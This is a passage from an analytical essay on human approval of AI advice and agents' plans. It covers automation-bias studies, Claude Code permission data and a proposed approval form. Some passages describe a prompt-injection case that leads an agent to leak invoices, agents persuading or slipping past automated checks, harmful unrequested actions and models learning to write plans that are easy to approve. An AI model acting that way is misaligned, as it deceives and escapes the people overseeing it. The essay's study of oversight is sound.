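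Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, searched for earlier studies of accountability in people working with automation and found only these two. He points out that a researcher posing as an authority was usually present in such experiments, whereas most people at work don't have an authority figure nearby. In his own experiment, 40 people played a computer game in which they could share resources with an automated partner. Half expected an interview afterwards, and the other half believed that nobody was collecting data.

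The two groups differed significantly in how many resources they shared, in their own scores and in their partner's scores. Judging by the title of *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, in which León, Chiou and Wilkins appear to describe the same experiment, the group expecting an interview shared more. But the combined score of player and partner didn't differ significantly, and neither did perceived workload or how ready people felt to justify their decisions. Expecting an interview seems to have made people more cooperative without making the pair more successful. The design also can't separate the effect of expecting an interview from the effect of knowing one is being recorded, which may have influenced the clinicians in the Chicago antibiotic trial too. Wilkins calls the results suggestive and not conclusive, and sharing with a partner is different from catching its mistakes.

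### Pilots who already felt accountable

The three researchers who ran the 2000 experiment also studied professionals. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) describes parallel studies of students and commercial pilots, who flew simulated flights with automated aids. In both groups, those who saw themselves as accountable for how they used the automation were significantly more likely to verify that it was working correctly, and made significantly fewer errors. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reports the findings in the same terms.

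The researchers had tried to create this feeling by imposing accountability on some of the pilots, but that made no significant difference to their performance. The relationship appeared only in a later analysis, when they compared pilots who said they felt accountable with those who did not.

Nobody randomly assigned the pilots to feel accountable, as an experiment would, so the two groups may have differed in other ways that explain the gap in checking. Suppose that half of 100 pilots are careful by habit and check the automation 80% of the time, while the other half check it 40% of the time. Suppose also that 80% of the careful pilots say they feel accountable, and 20% of the others do. The 50 who feel accountable would then be 40 careful pilots and 10 others, who together check 72% of the time. The 50 who don't would check 48% of the time. The gap is 24 points, even though feeling accountable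 has no effect on checking in this example.

Causation could also run the other way, since a pilot who had just spent a flight checking instruments might well report afterwards that they felt accountable for doing so.

Accountability may still help professionals even though imposing it on the pilots failed, since a study can miss a modest effect. Airline pilots already answer to their employer and the regulator for their passengers' safety every working day, so a researcher's request may add little. Students in a psychology laboratory usually answer to nobody, which leaves more room for improvement. Experienced approvers are probably more like the pilots, because they already know that somebody might ask about a lost database and don't need a new rule to inform them.

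When pilots described how they had made their decisions, they were also likely to "remember" cues that they had expected to see but that had not been there. This is a serious problem for written reasons, because an approver who has relied on the tool's rating may sincerely write that the log showed a successful restore test when it didn't, since such a test usually comes with a full backup. The note would be specific but wrong. Asking the approver whether they meant it would not help, but requiring them to attach the log entry would.

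### Telling people about their responsibility or about the tool's mistakes

Kupfer and colleagues compared a written reminder of responsibility with a warning about errors. The 93 participants, mostly psychology students, acted as human-resources staff. For each of two jobs, they had up to ten minutes to choose five out of ten applicants using a dashboard that rated each applicant's suitability. The researchers planted three errors in each set of ratings. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement, and underrated one because it did not recognise their academic title. Participants could find these errors only by opening the applicants' individual pages. Software recorded their clicks, the pages they visited and the time they spent.

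Everyone received basic instructions. One group also read that the dashboard was only meant to support decisions, that data protection law required them to verify its assessments, and that they were responsible for the choice. They were told that they would answer questions about their reasoning afterwards. Another group read how the system extracted and compared information, that similar systems had made errors, and that it was essential to check all the relevant information before deciding.

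The group that read about errors checked more than the group given only basic instructions, and rated its own decisions more highly. The group that read about responsibility did not check more, which Kupfer and colleagues had not expected. Across all participants, those who opened more of the detailed pages chose more suitable applicants, with correlations of 0.49 for the first job and 0.34 for the second. These correlations have the same weakness as the pilots' results, because conscientious people may both check more and choose better.

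The reminder affected how participants explained their checking. They rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that they had checked the dashboard because they felt responsible under data protection law. The responsibility group averaged 3.50 and the group with basic instructions 2.64. Some of that gap must exist because only the responsibility group had read about the law. Although the software recorded no extra checking by that group, an organisation that relied on what its approvers said about themselves would have judged the reminder a success.

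Skitka found something similar in the NASA study, where the students made their errors although they had learned in training that the decisions were primarily theirs. People who are told they are responsible learn that they will be blamed for mistakes, but not what might be wrong or where to look for it.

The accountability in the dashboard study was also weak. Participants expected questions but didn't know who would read their answers or whether anyone would judge them, and nobody asked them any. The essay-grading experiments suggest that giving reasons matters little without a critical reader. With around 30 people in each group, the study could also have missed a small effect. The study therefore doesn't contradict the 2000 experiment, but it does resemble the practice in many organisations of adding a sentence about responsibility to a screen.

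It is hard to tell why the warning worked. Skitka's students also knew that their aid could fail, but that didn't prevent their errors. They were steering the whole time, though, while the dashboard participants could open another page whenever they liked. The warning also came with an explanation of how the system worked and an instruction to check everything, so any of the three may have made the difference.

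Kupfer and colleagues describe earlier studies that suggest practice with real mistakes helps. In tasks that involved supervising an industrial process, people who had seen the supporting system fail during training relied on it less afterwards. In a flight simulation, participants who learned about automation bias and were encouraged to verify did better than those who were only prompted to verify. Pairs were as prone to automation bias as individuals. A company that responds to a failure by adding a second approver may therefore gain nothing, especially if each approver assumes that the other has checked. It might gain more by showing all its approvers five plans that the tool wrongly rated as safe, which would take an hour.

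### Deciding before seeing the advice

Accountability is meant to make people think harder about advice they have already seen. Another remedy is to require them to form their own view first. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, call devices of this kind *cognitive forcing functions* and found that they can reduce over-reliance on AI. In the merge, the tool would hide its rating until the approver had written down which step worried them most. An approver who had named step 4 could then compare that specific concern with the "Low risk" rating.

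Reading the plan's six steps before seeing the tool's warnings seems well suited to preventing omission errors. Once the tool has listed two minor warnings, the rest of the plan looks fine by comparison, and requiring reasons afterwards comes too late to undo that impression. Someone who reads the steps first has no list to treat as a cue to stop checking.

Recording a view before seeing the tool's rating also gives a later reader better evidence. If the approver's first note raises a concern about step 4 and the final decision omits it, the reader can see where the tool changed the approver's mind and ask why. If approvers' first views always match the tool's rating, either the tool is very good or the approvers are seeing the rating before they record their views.

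Commitment and accountability can work against each other. In the political-opinion experiment, marking a position first simplified people's thoughts only if they expected to defend it. An approver whose first view goes to the head of engineering may therefore defend it against good advice, and so rely on the machine too little instead of too much. Keeping the first note private until the decision is final might avoid this, but that is a guess, because the experiment didn't involve machine advice.

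The wider evidence on such remedies is mixed. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people relied on AI advice when they should. Interventions had a positive effect on appropriate reliance in seven studies, a negative effect in five and no explicit effect in six. In 20 of the 22 studies, people decided in several steps, usually by answering, seeing the advice and then answering again. Much of what researchers know about reliance therefore comes from people who had already done what this remedy requires. Approvers normally see the plan and the recommendation together, so their reliance may be worse than these experiments suggest.

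### Testing hypotheses instead of reading a recommendation

The most radical alternative is to remove the recommendation and leave the evidence. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, call this a *hypothesis-driven* design. They had 290 people in Britain judge whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words. Some sets contained misleading words. One group had no AI help. Another saw a yes-or-no recommendation, prepared with GPT-4 to be right 70% of the time. Two more groups saw a recommendation with either an explanation or tools for exploring other interpretations. The last group could explore the evidence and its uncertainties but saw no recommendation.

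Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. Benk and Miller then used signal detection theory, which separates how well people tell two kinds of case apart from how much evidence they want before saying yes. If *H* is the share of real themes that a person accepts and *F* the share of false ones, the two measures are

*d′* = *Z*(*H*) − *Z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*Z*(*H*) + *Z*(*F*)]

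where *Z* converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. A higher *d′* means better discrimination. A lower *c* means that the person says yes on weaker evidence, and a *c* of zero means no leaning either way.

Discrimination didn't differ significantly between the groups, but thresholds did. The table shows how much *c* differed from the baseline of 1.16 among people without AI help.

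| What people saw | Change in *c* |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | −0.19 |
| Recommendation with explanation | −0.34 |
| Recommendation with tools for exploring alternatives | −0.21 |
| Tools only, no recommendation | −0.09 (within chance) |

Such a shift could make an approver look more accurate while letting more bad plans through. Suppose that "yes" means approving a plan and that 50 plans in 1,000 are bad. An approver with a *d′* of 2 and a *c* of −0.30 refuses about 92 good plans and passes 12 bad ones. If the tool's explanations lower *c* by 0.34, the same approver refuses 48 good plans and passes 18 bad ones. Total mistakes fall from 104 to 66, but the number of bad plans approved rises by half.

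Benk and Miller call the shift a hidden bias, which assumes that people without help had the right threshold. But their baseline of 1.16 is far from neutral, meaning they were very reluctant to say yes, and the recommendations moved the people who received them closer to neutral. That may do no harm in a word puzzle. The finding relevant to approvals is that the recommendations shifted people's standards without making them any better at telling true from false. People who knew more about the subject did better at the task, but their thresholds shifted just as much.

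The explanations are the most worrying detail for written reasons, because they went with the largest shift and are the easiest thing to copy into a box that asks for a reason. Tools for exploring alternatives made little difference when the recommendation was still on the screen. Offering the tools without the recommendation kept thresholds close to those of people without help, but people took 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 seconds with a plain recommendation. At the same ratio, someone who spends five minutes on each of 20 plans a day would need another 68 minutes.

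None of Benk and Miller's groups had to answer to anyone, so the experiment can't show whether accountability would have held thresholds steady. But their comparison suggests that a company could replace "Low risk, approve" with a short list of ways a merge can fail, and have the tool show the evidence for and against each one. Next to "The backup can't be restored", it would show the date of the last successful restore and note that this plan runs the test after the deletion. The approver would then write which failure is most likely and what rules it out. They could no longer answer that the tool had approved the plan, because it would not have done so. The weakness of this design is that the list may be incomplete, and the approver may take the absence of a failure from it as reassurance, which is the kind of omission error the design was meant to prevent. An empty line that the approver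 has to fill in before the list appears would at least make them look for a failure of their own first.

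## Requiring reasons for approving the plans of AI agents

The flight aid and the job-centre tool gave advice that a person then acted on, whereas an AI agent carries out its own proposals once somebody approves them. The approver is often the person who gave the agent the task and wants it finished, so they may not have to explain the approval to anyone.

### What users of one coding agent approve

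Claude Code is a coding agent sold by the AI company Anthropic. In its manual mode, it asks the user's permission before it runs most commands, and it can present a plan for approval before it starts work. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans.

The company also tested whether people notice danger in these prompts. A research firm hired 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%). Anthropic's automated check, a language model that reviews each command before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The totals Anthropic gives imply the following split:

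| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Testers refused about 15% of the commands that the check blocked and 5% of those that it allowed. They seem to have been poor at finding what the check missed, though six refusals are too few to be sure. Adding a tester after the check would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

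Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. Fatigue or habit could explain the testers' decline, though sessions with many prompts may have differed in other ways.

Anthropic sells the product and commissioned the study, and it published the results to support making automated approval the default. The testers worked in a practice environment, so they didn't risk losing their own files. They knew that the researchers were evaluating them, but not on what. Nobody had to give a reason for approving, and Anthropic mentions no reward for catching the command. The study therefore measures how people use a bare approve button when little is at stake. Anthropic also doesn't report how many safe commands the testers refused. Willison (2026), a software developer commenting on the announcement in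 *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that automated approval is better than constant prompts. But he points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through, and he wants more independent confirmation of the company's security claims.

Evidence from real use points the same way but is harder to interpret. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with automated approval. A language model graded the harm. Users chose their own approval mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

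Users may reject a plan because they want a different approach or have thought of something to add, so the 39% rejection rate for plans isn't strong evidence that people examine plans much more closely than commands. If 5% of plans were faulty and users caught every one, those plans would account for only five of every 39 rejections. Anthropic doesn't report how many rejected plans contained a fault, or how many faulty plans users accepted.

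### Experiments on reviewing agents' plans

In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) had 248 people use an agent for six everyday tasks, such as paying off a credit card, setting an alarm and booking flights. The researchers planted faults in three of the agent's six plans, so they knew which ones were bad. Some participants could edit the plans, and the rest had to use them as they were. Everyone then said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct result.

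Among participants who couldn't edit, between 3% and 21% distrusted the faulty plans, depending on the plan and the group. Between 81% and 97% trusted the sound ones. Most people trusted the plan whether or not it was sound, so their trust in the sound plans doesn't show good judgment.

One of the faulty plans resembles the database merge because its fault was structural. The user wanted to buy euros and sell dollars, and the plan put both transactions into one main step. The agent turned each main step into exactly one action, so it carried out only one of the transactions. Participants had learned the one-action rule in a tutorial, but someone who forgot it would have seen nothing wrong with the plan.

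Being able to edit the plans didn't solve the problem. Of the 121 participants who could edit, 104 changed at least one plan. On a five-point scale, their edits raised the average quality of the currency plan from 2.0 to about 2.3, but lowered that of the three sound plans from 5.0 to between 4.3 and 4.8. He and colleagues used GPT-3.5, which is now an old model, and they asked about trust, not approval. Newer agents make fewer mistakes of this kind, but users would then be less likely to expect the ones that remain.

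People judge an agent's requests better when the approval screen contains the information they need. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studied requests that look harmless on their own. For example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but hidden instructions in a document lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file. The agent later asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and file name look ordinary, so the user can spot the problem only from the earlier steps.

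Eighty unpaid volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. Each person saw one of four screens.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
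| The same facts, arranged to show the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The last screen showed the reviewer that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that sending it would transfer those rows to the auditor. It included no warning that this broke the user's instructions.

Reviewers caught 45% of unsafe requests on the first screen and 76% on the last, while their refusals of legitimate requests rose from 8% to 14%. If they had only become stricter, they would have had to refuse about 29% of legitimate requests to catch that many unsafe ones, under the bell-curve assumption used earlier for the approver who becomes more cautious. So they probably got better at telling unsafe requests from legitimate ones.

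Most of the reduction in unsafe approvals came from adding facts. Arranging the facts reduced them by about eight more points, but this could be due to chance, since the estimate ranged from 20 points fewer unsafe approvals to four points more. Half the requests the volunteers saw were unsafe, which would keep them alert. Arranging the facts didn't help when the violation depended on a chain of several files. In those cases, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests whether or not the facts were arranged.

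### A question about the plan is not enough by itself

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) ran the closest thing to a test of required reasons, reported in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. They had 214 people review an AI system's plans and drafts for five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained a planted fault: a wrong step, a missing step or unnecessary steps. Every group gave a first opinion and later a final assessment. One group did nothing in between. A second had to name an assumption behind one of the steps, a third had to pick the most critical step and say what would happen if it failed or changed, and a fourth did both exercises.

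The group that imagined a step failing accepted faulty plans most often, and the group that looked for assumptions did so least often. The gap between these two groups was larger than chance would explain, but neither differed reliably from the group that answered no question. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that asking about assumptions works best. But in their second analysis, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, people who looked for assumptions were less accurate than those who answered no question. The experiment therefore does not firmly support either question.

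It does give a reason not to trust what approvers say about such questions, because participants found the question about a failing step more helpful. That question was also the most similar to one a company might put on an approval form.

The experiment didn't test written reasons for approving. Every group, including the one with no question, wrote feedback on the plan and could earn a bonus for good feedback, so comparing the groups doesn't show what writing adds. The questions had no right answers, and nobody checked the replies against anything. None of the faulty plans had steps in the wrong order, which is the fault in the database merge.

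No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to approve agents' plans with or without writing down their reasons. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) lists a reason tied to evidence as one thing a workflow might require before someone accepts a high-risk change. It warns that this requirement may improve the average result in an experiment while teaching experienced reviewers to enter meaningless text. The doctors' reasons for overriding drug alerts became meaningless in this way, so an experiment on agents' plans would have to run for months to be convincing.

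### Reviewing the code but not the commands

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review.

An AI agent can do harm that never appears in the code it writes. It can delete data with a command or expose a password by reading a file, even if the finished program looks perfect. A company that requires a second engineer to review every software change might therefore believe that this review covers the database merge, when the deletion is a single command that does not appear in the code under review.

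Developers who knew about security or privacy incidents, or about worrying practices, approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't. This is probably because people who use agents heavily hear about more incidents and also approve more requests, not because awareness makes people careless, but the survey can't distinguish these explanations. Still, it gives no sign that awareness alone makes people careful. Similarly, a reminder of legal responsibility didn't make the human-resources participants check more.

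These are self-reports from volunteers, and Wu and colleagues don't claim that the sample represents developers in general. They kept 203 of 583 submissions after removing duplicates, suspiciously fast answers and a few from bots. People may understate how often they approve without looking, in which case the true figure is higher than 61%.

Reviewing the code is also hard. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which developers found unfamiliar agent-written code hard to review and sometimes took passing tests as evidence that it was correct. Mitchell and colleagues describe the same developers as distant from the code they have to check. An approver who didn't write a program or think through its design has to work out how it works and why it was designed that way before a written reason can mean much.

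### What makes agents a harder case

The antibiotic prompt appeared only for a short list of diagnoses, but Anthropic writes that permission prompts require dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. At the median times in the study by Hossain and colleagues, reviewing 200 requests would take 54 minutes with the shortest description and an hour and 51 minutes with the clearest screen. Spending five minutes writing reasons for each request would add almost 17 hours. People required to give reasons for every request would therefore write boilerplate from the first day.

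An approver who has to write why the merge is safe can copy the explanation the agent supplies with its request, which will be fluent and specific to the plan but may be wrong. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automated check that sees what the user asked for and which commands the agent wants to run, but not the agent's own messages. The engineers removed those messages so that the agent couldn't persuade the check to make a bad decision. When they let the check read the messages and the results of the agent's earlier commands, it did worse on a set of real cases. A tired person probably wouldn't resist the same explanations better, although nobody has made that comparison.

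Some steps in a plan are too vague for the approver to check. Step 3 of the merge combines the entries of customers who appear twice, but the plan doesn't state how the agent will decide that two entries belong to one customer. If it matches surnames and addresses, it may combine a father and son who share both. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) makes the general point that a person who approves a high-level plan can't catch an error in the low-level details. In an example from He et al., the travel plan was sound, but the agent usually chose an itinerary that didn't fit the request when it carried the plan out. The trip was correct for 6% of participants who only watched and 23% of those who could approve or correct each action.

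Approval also takes time that competitors may not be spending. Anthropic reports that users of automated approval on its business plans complete about 25% more code changes. People who choose automation may be more productive anyway, but a manager who sees that figure will still want to know why their own team has to write reasons. Anthropic also reports that 62% of users have at some point switched off permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. A rule requiring written reasons covers only the requests that still reach a person, so a rule burdensome enough to make users switch off the checks can leave fewer plans under review than no rule. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* therefore recommends measuring whether users bypass such a gate.

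### Oversight that wears out the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues argue in their position paper that loss of knowledge is a deeper problem than boredom. Supervising an agent takes knowledge of the work, which people keep by doing it. Someone who has approved merges for three years without performing one may forget what goes wrong in them. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this *irony of automation* in 1983, observing that the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is for its rare failures.

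They add that approvals may affect how later agents write plans. If a developer trains its next model partly on what users approved, and tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, the model learns to write confident plans that leave out awkward details. Its plans become easier to approve but no safer. This can happen without anyone intending it, because the training counts an approval as evidence of a good plan.

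The evidence for the wider argument is uneven. Research on automation supports the claim that people lose skills, but some of the findings on AI are early, and Mitchell and colleagues describe the feedback loop as potential. They consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent waits for permission to act.

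Their proposed remedies include questions at high-stakes moments, such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?", planted errors, breaks, and periods in which approvers do the work themselves. They also want the approver to be someone who gains nothing from the approval, which rules out the usual arrangement with coding agents. They haven't tested these remedies together. They warn that measuring how people review is a form of workplace surveillance, and that an employer could use the results against its staff.

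### Fewer decisions, or a machine that decides

One response is to ask people to approve fewer actions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) holds that people can't approve every action when agents carry out long sequences of them. It recommends human decisions at defined points, chosen by how risky and reversible the actions are, along with monitoring, batch review and help from AI. Agents that prove reliable would need fewer approvals.

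The developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues want something similar. In more than half of their answers about what would make them grant agents more autonomy, they asked for agents that are bounded, observable or reversible.

When an agent asks for approval matters as much as how often it asks. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* calls it "notification rather than control" when an agent presents a batch of finished work that includes an irreversible step. In the merge, the agent could back up both databases, test the backup by restoring it, copy the records and combine the duplicates without asking anybody, then stop before deleting the old database. The approver would face one decision instead of having to judge the whole plan in advance. They could also see the result of the restore test and a sample of the combined customer records, neither of which exists when the agent first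 submits its plan.

Automated checks can handle much of the rest. Suppose an agent issues 1,000 commands, one of them dangerous, and a check blocks 89% of dangerous commands and 0.4% of safe ones, the rate Anthropic found on 10,000 commands from its own employees. The check would block about five commands, usually including the dangerous one. A person who reviewed only blocked commands would find that nearly one in five was dangerous, and so would have much more reason to pay attention than if one in a thousand were. This is a rough estimate because the two rates come from different tests. Claude Code itself sends most blocked commands back to the agent to find another way.

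Commands that the check allows then run without human review. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the check missed 17% of 52 real agent actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. In most of the misses that the engineers examined, it had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, one user's instruction to "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) didn't clearly permit overwriting the project's history. Willison worries about a different gap, in which a seemingly ordinary instruction installs a malicious package. He would rather run agents without access to anything that could do serious harm.

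Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems, and deleting a database is one. The case for automated checks therefore leaves a small number of serious decisions to people. A few minutes of writing hardly changes how readily someone approves a plan in these cases, so they are the best place to try requiring written reasons.

### Two forms for the database merge

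Suppose the company keeps the original six-step plan and requires a written reason for approving it. One version of the form has an open box headed "Reason for approval". The approver writes "Reviewed, low risk" and the merge goes ahead.

A reader can verify from that entry who approved the plan and when. "Reviewed" can't be checked, because the approver doesn't say what they reviewed. "Low risk" is an opinion, which the approver could blame on the agent's summary if the plan failed. An approver who spent 20 minutes on the plan and one who spent two seconds might write the same words.

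The other version has three questions:

1. Which step can't be undone?
2. What did you check, and where?
3. What would have changed your answer?

An approver who examined the plan might answer the first two questions with "Step 4" and "The backup log. Nobody has restored this database since March." They might start answering the third with "A backup that doesn't restore", realise that they wouldn't find this out until step 5, and send the plan back with steps 4 and 5 swapped.

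But the approver might read only the agent's summary, or ask a language model to fill in the form. The answers might be "Step 4", "Step 1 backs up both databases and step 5 tests the restore" and "A failed restore test". These sound competent, so the approver might approve the plan. The table shows what a reader could do with these answers.

| Answer | What the reader can compare it with | What the reader finds |
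|---|---|---|
| "Step 4" | The plan | Correct |
| "Step 1 backs up both databases and step 5 tests the restore" | The plan | Correct, but the approver checked nothing outside the plan |
| "A failed restore test" | The order of the steps | The result arrives after the deletion, too late to change anything |

The third answer reveals the fault because it names the evidence that would have stopped the approver, and the plan shows that they approved it before that evidence could exist. A reader can find the fault by comparing the answer with the plan, without knowing whether the approver was diligent or whether a person wrote the answer. If approvers chose the deciding test from the plan's steps, a program could do part of this check by holding any plan that puts the test after the irreversible step.

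This works only if somebody makes the comparison before step 4 runs. A reader who opens the form the next morning will find the error too late to save the database. The company could hold the deletion until a second person has read the three answers, which is practical if few plans need it. If an approver handles 40 requests a day, two of them contain an irreversible step, and each form takes five minutes, the forms add ten minutes a day.

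The approver should answer the second question from a source outside the plan and attach the log entry. The form could also appear before the agent's summary, so that the approver bases the answers on the six steps.

The form has weaknesses. It directs attention to irreversible steps, and so perhaps away from the father and son in step 3. After 50 merges, approvers will have a stock answer to each question, and the company will have to change the questions or ask about particular steps. If only approvals require the form, careful approvers have a small reason to refuse, so a refusal should also require a line on which step to change. Ghosh and colleagues tested a question about a failing step that closely resembled the first question here, and it didn't help. Their participants couldn't be wrong and had no log to open, which may explain the result. Until somebody tests the three questions,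 it is safer to claim that they give a reader something to verify than that they make approvers think.

### What the law and AI developers ask for in writing

The rules on human oversight put less emphasis on written reasons than one might expect. Gaube and colleagues explain that Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems to reduce the risks that remain after technical safeguards. Mitchell and colleagues summarize the article as requiring that overseers be able to watch for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the system's output, and override or reverse it. A person could do all of this without writing down why they let a decision stand.

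The duties for high-risk systems don't yet apply. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The high-risk category covers uses such as hiring, so Article 14 would apply to a tool that sorted job applicants but normally not to an ordinary merge of customer databases. Companies that want written reasons for such merges will have to require them themselves.

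AI developers face a much larger approval decision when they train a new model. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed safety cases as a condition for continuing frontier training runs, which produce the most capable models. Safety cases suit this decision better than they suit ordinary permission prompts, because frontier runs are few, expensive and slow, and the stakes would justify a month of writing.

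The Nimrod Review describes a safety case that was long and detailed but wrong about facts that any mechanic could have corrected. A developer's safety case would have the same weakness if the people writing it already expected the run to continue. The developer also gains from continuing, so the effort it puts into the document would be poor evidence that the run is safe.

The questions on the merge form apply here too. Reviewers could ask what the developer can't undo, such as an agent's escape from its test environment, which checks people outside the company can repeat, and which test result would stop the run. The developer should answer the last question before training starts, because once the result is known, it will be tempting to find a reason to dismiss it.
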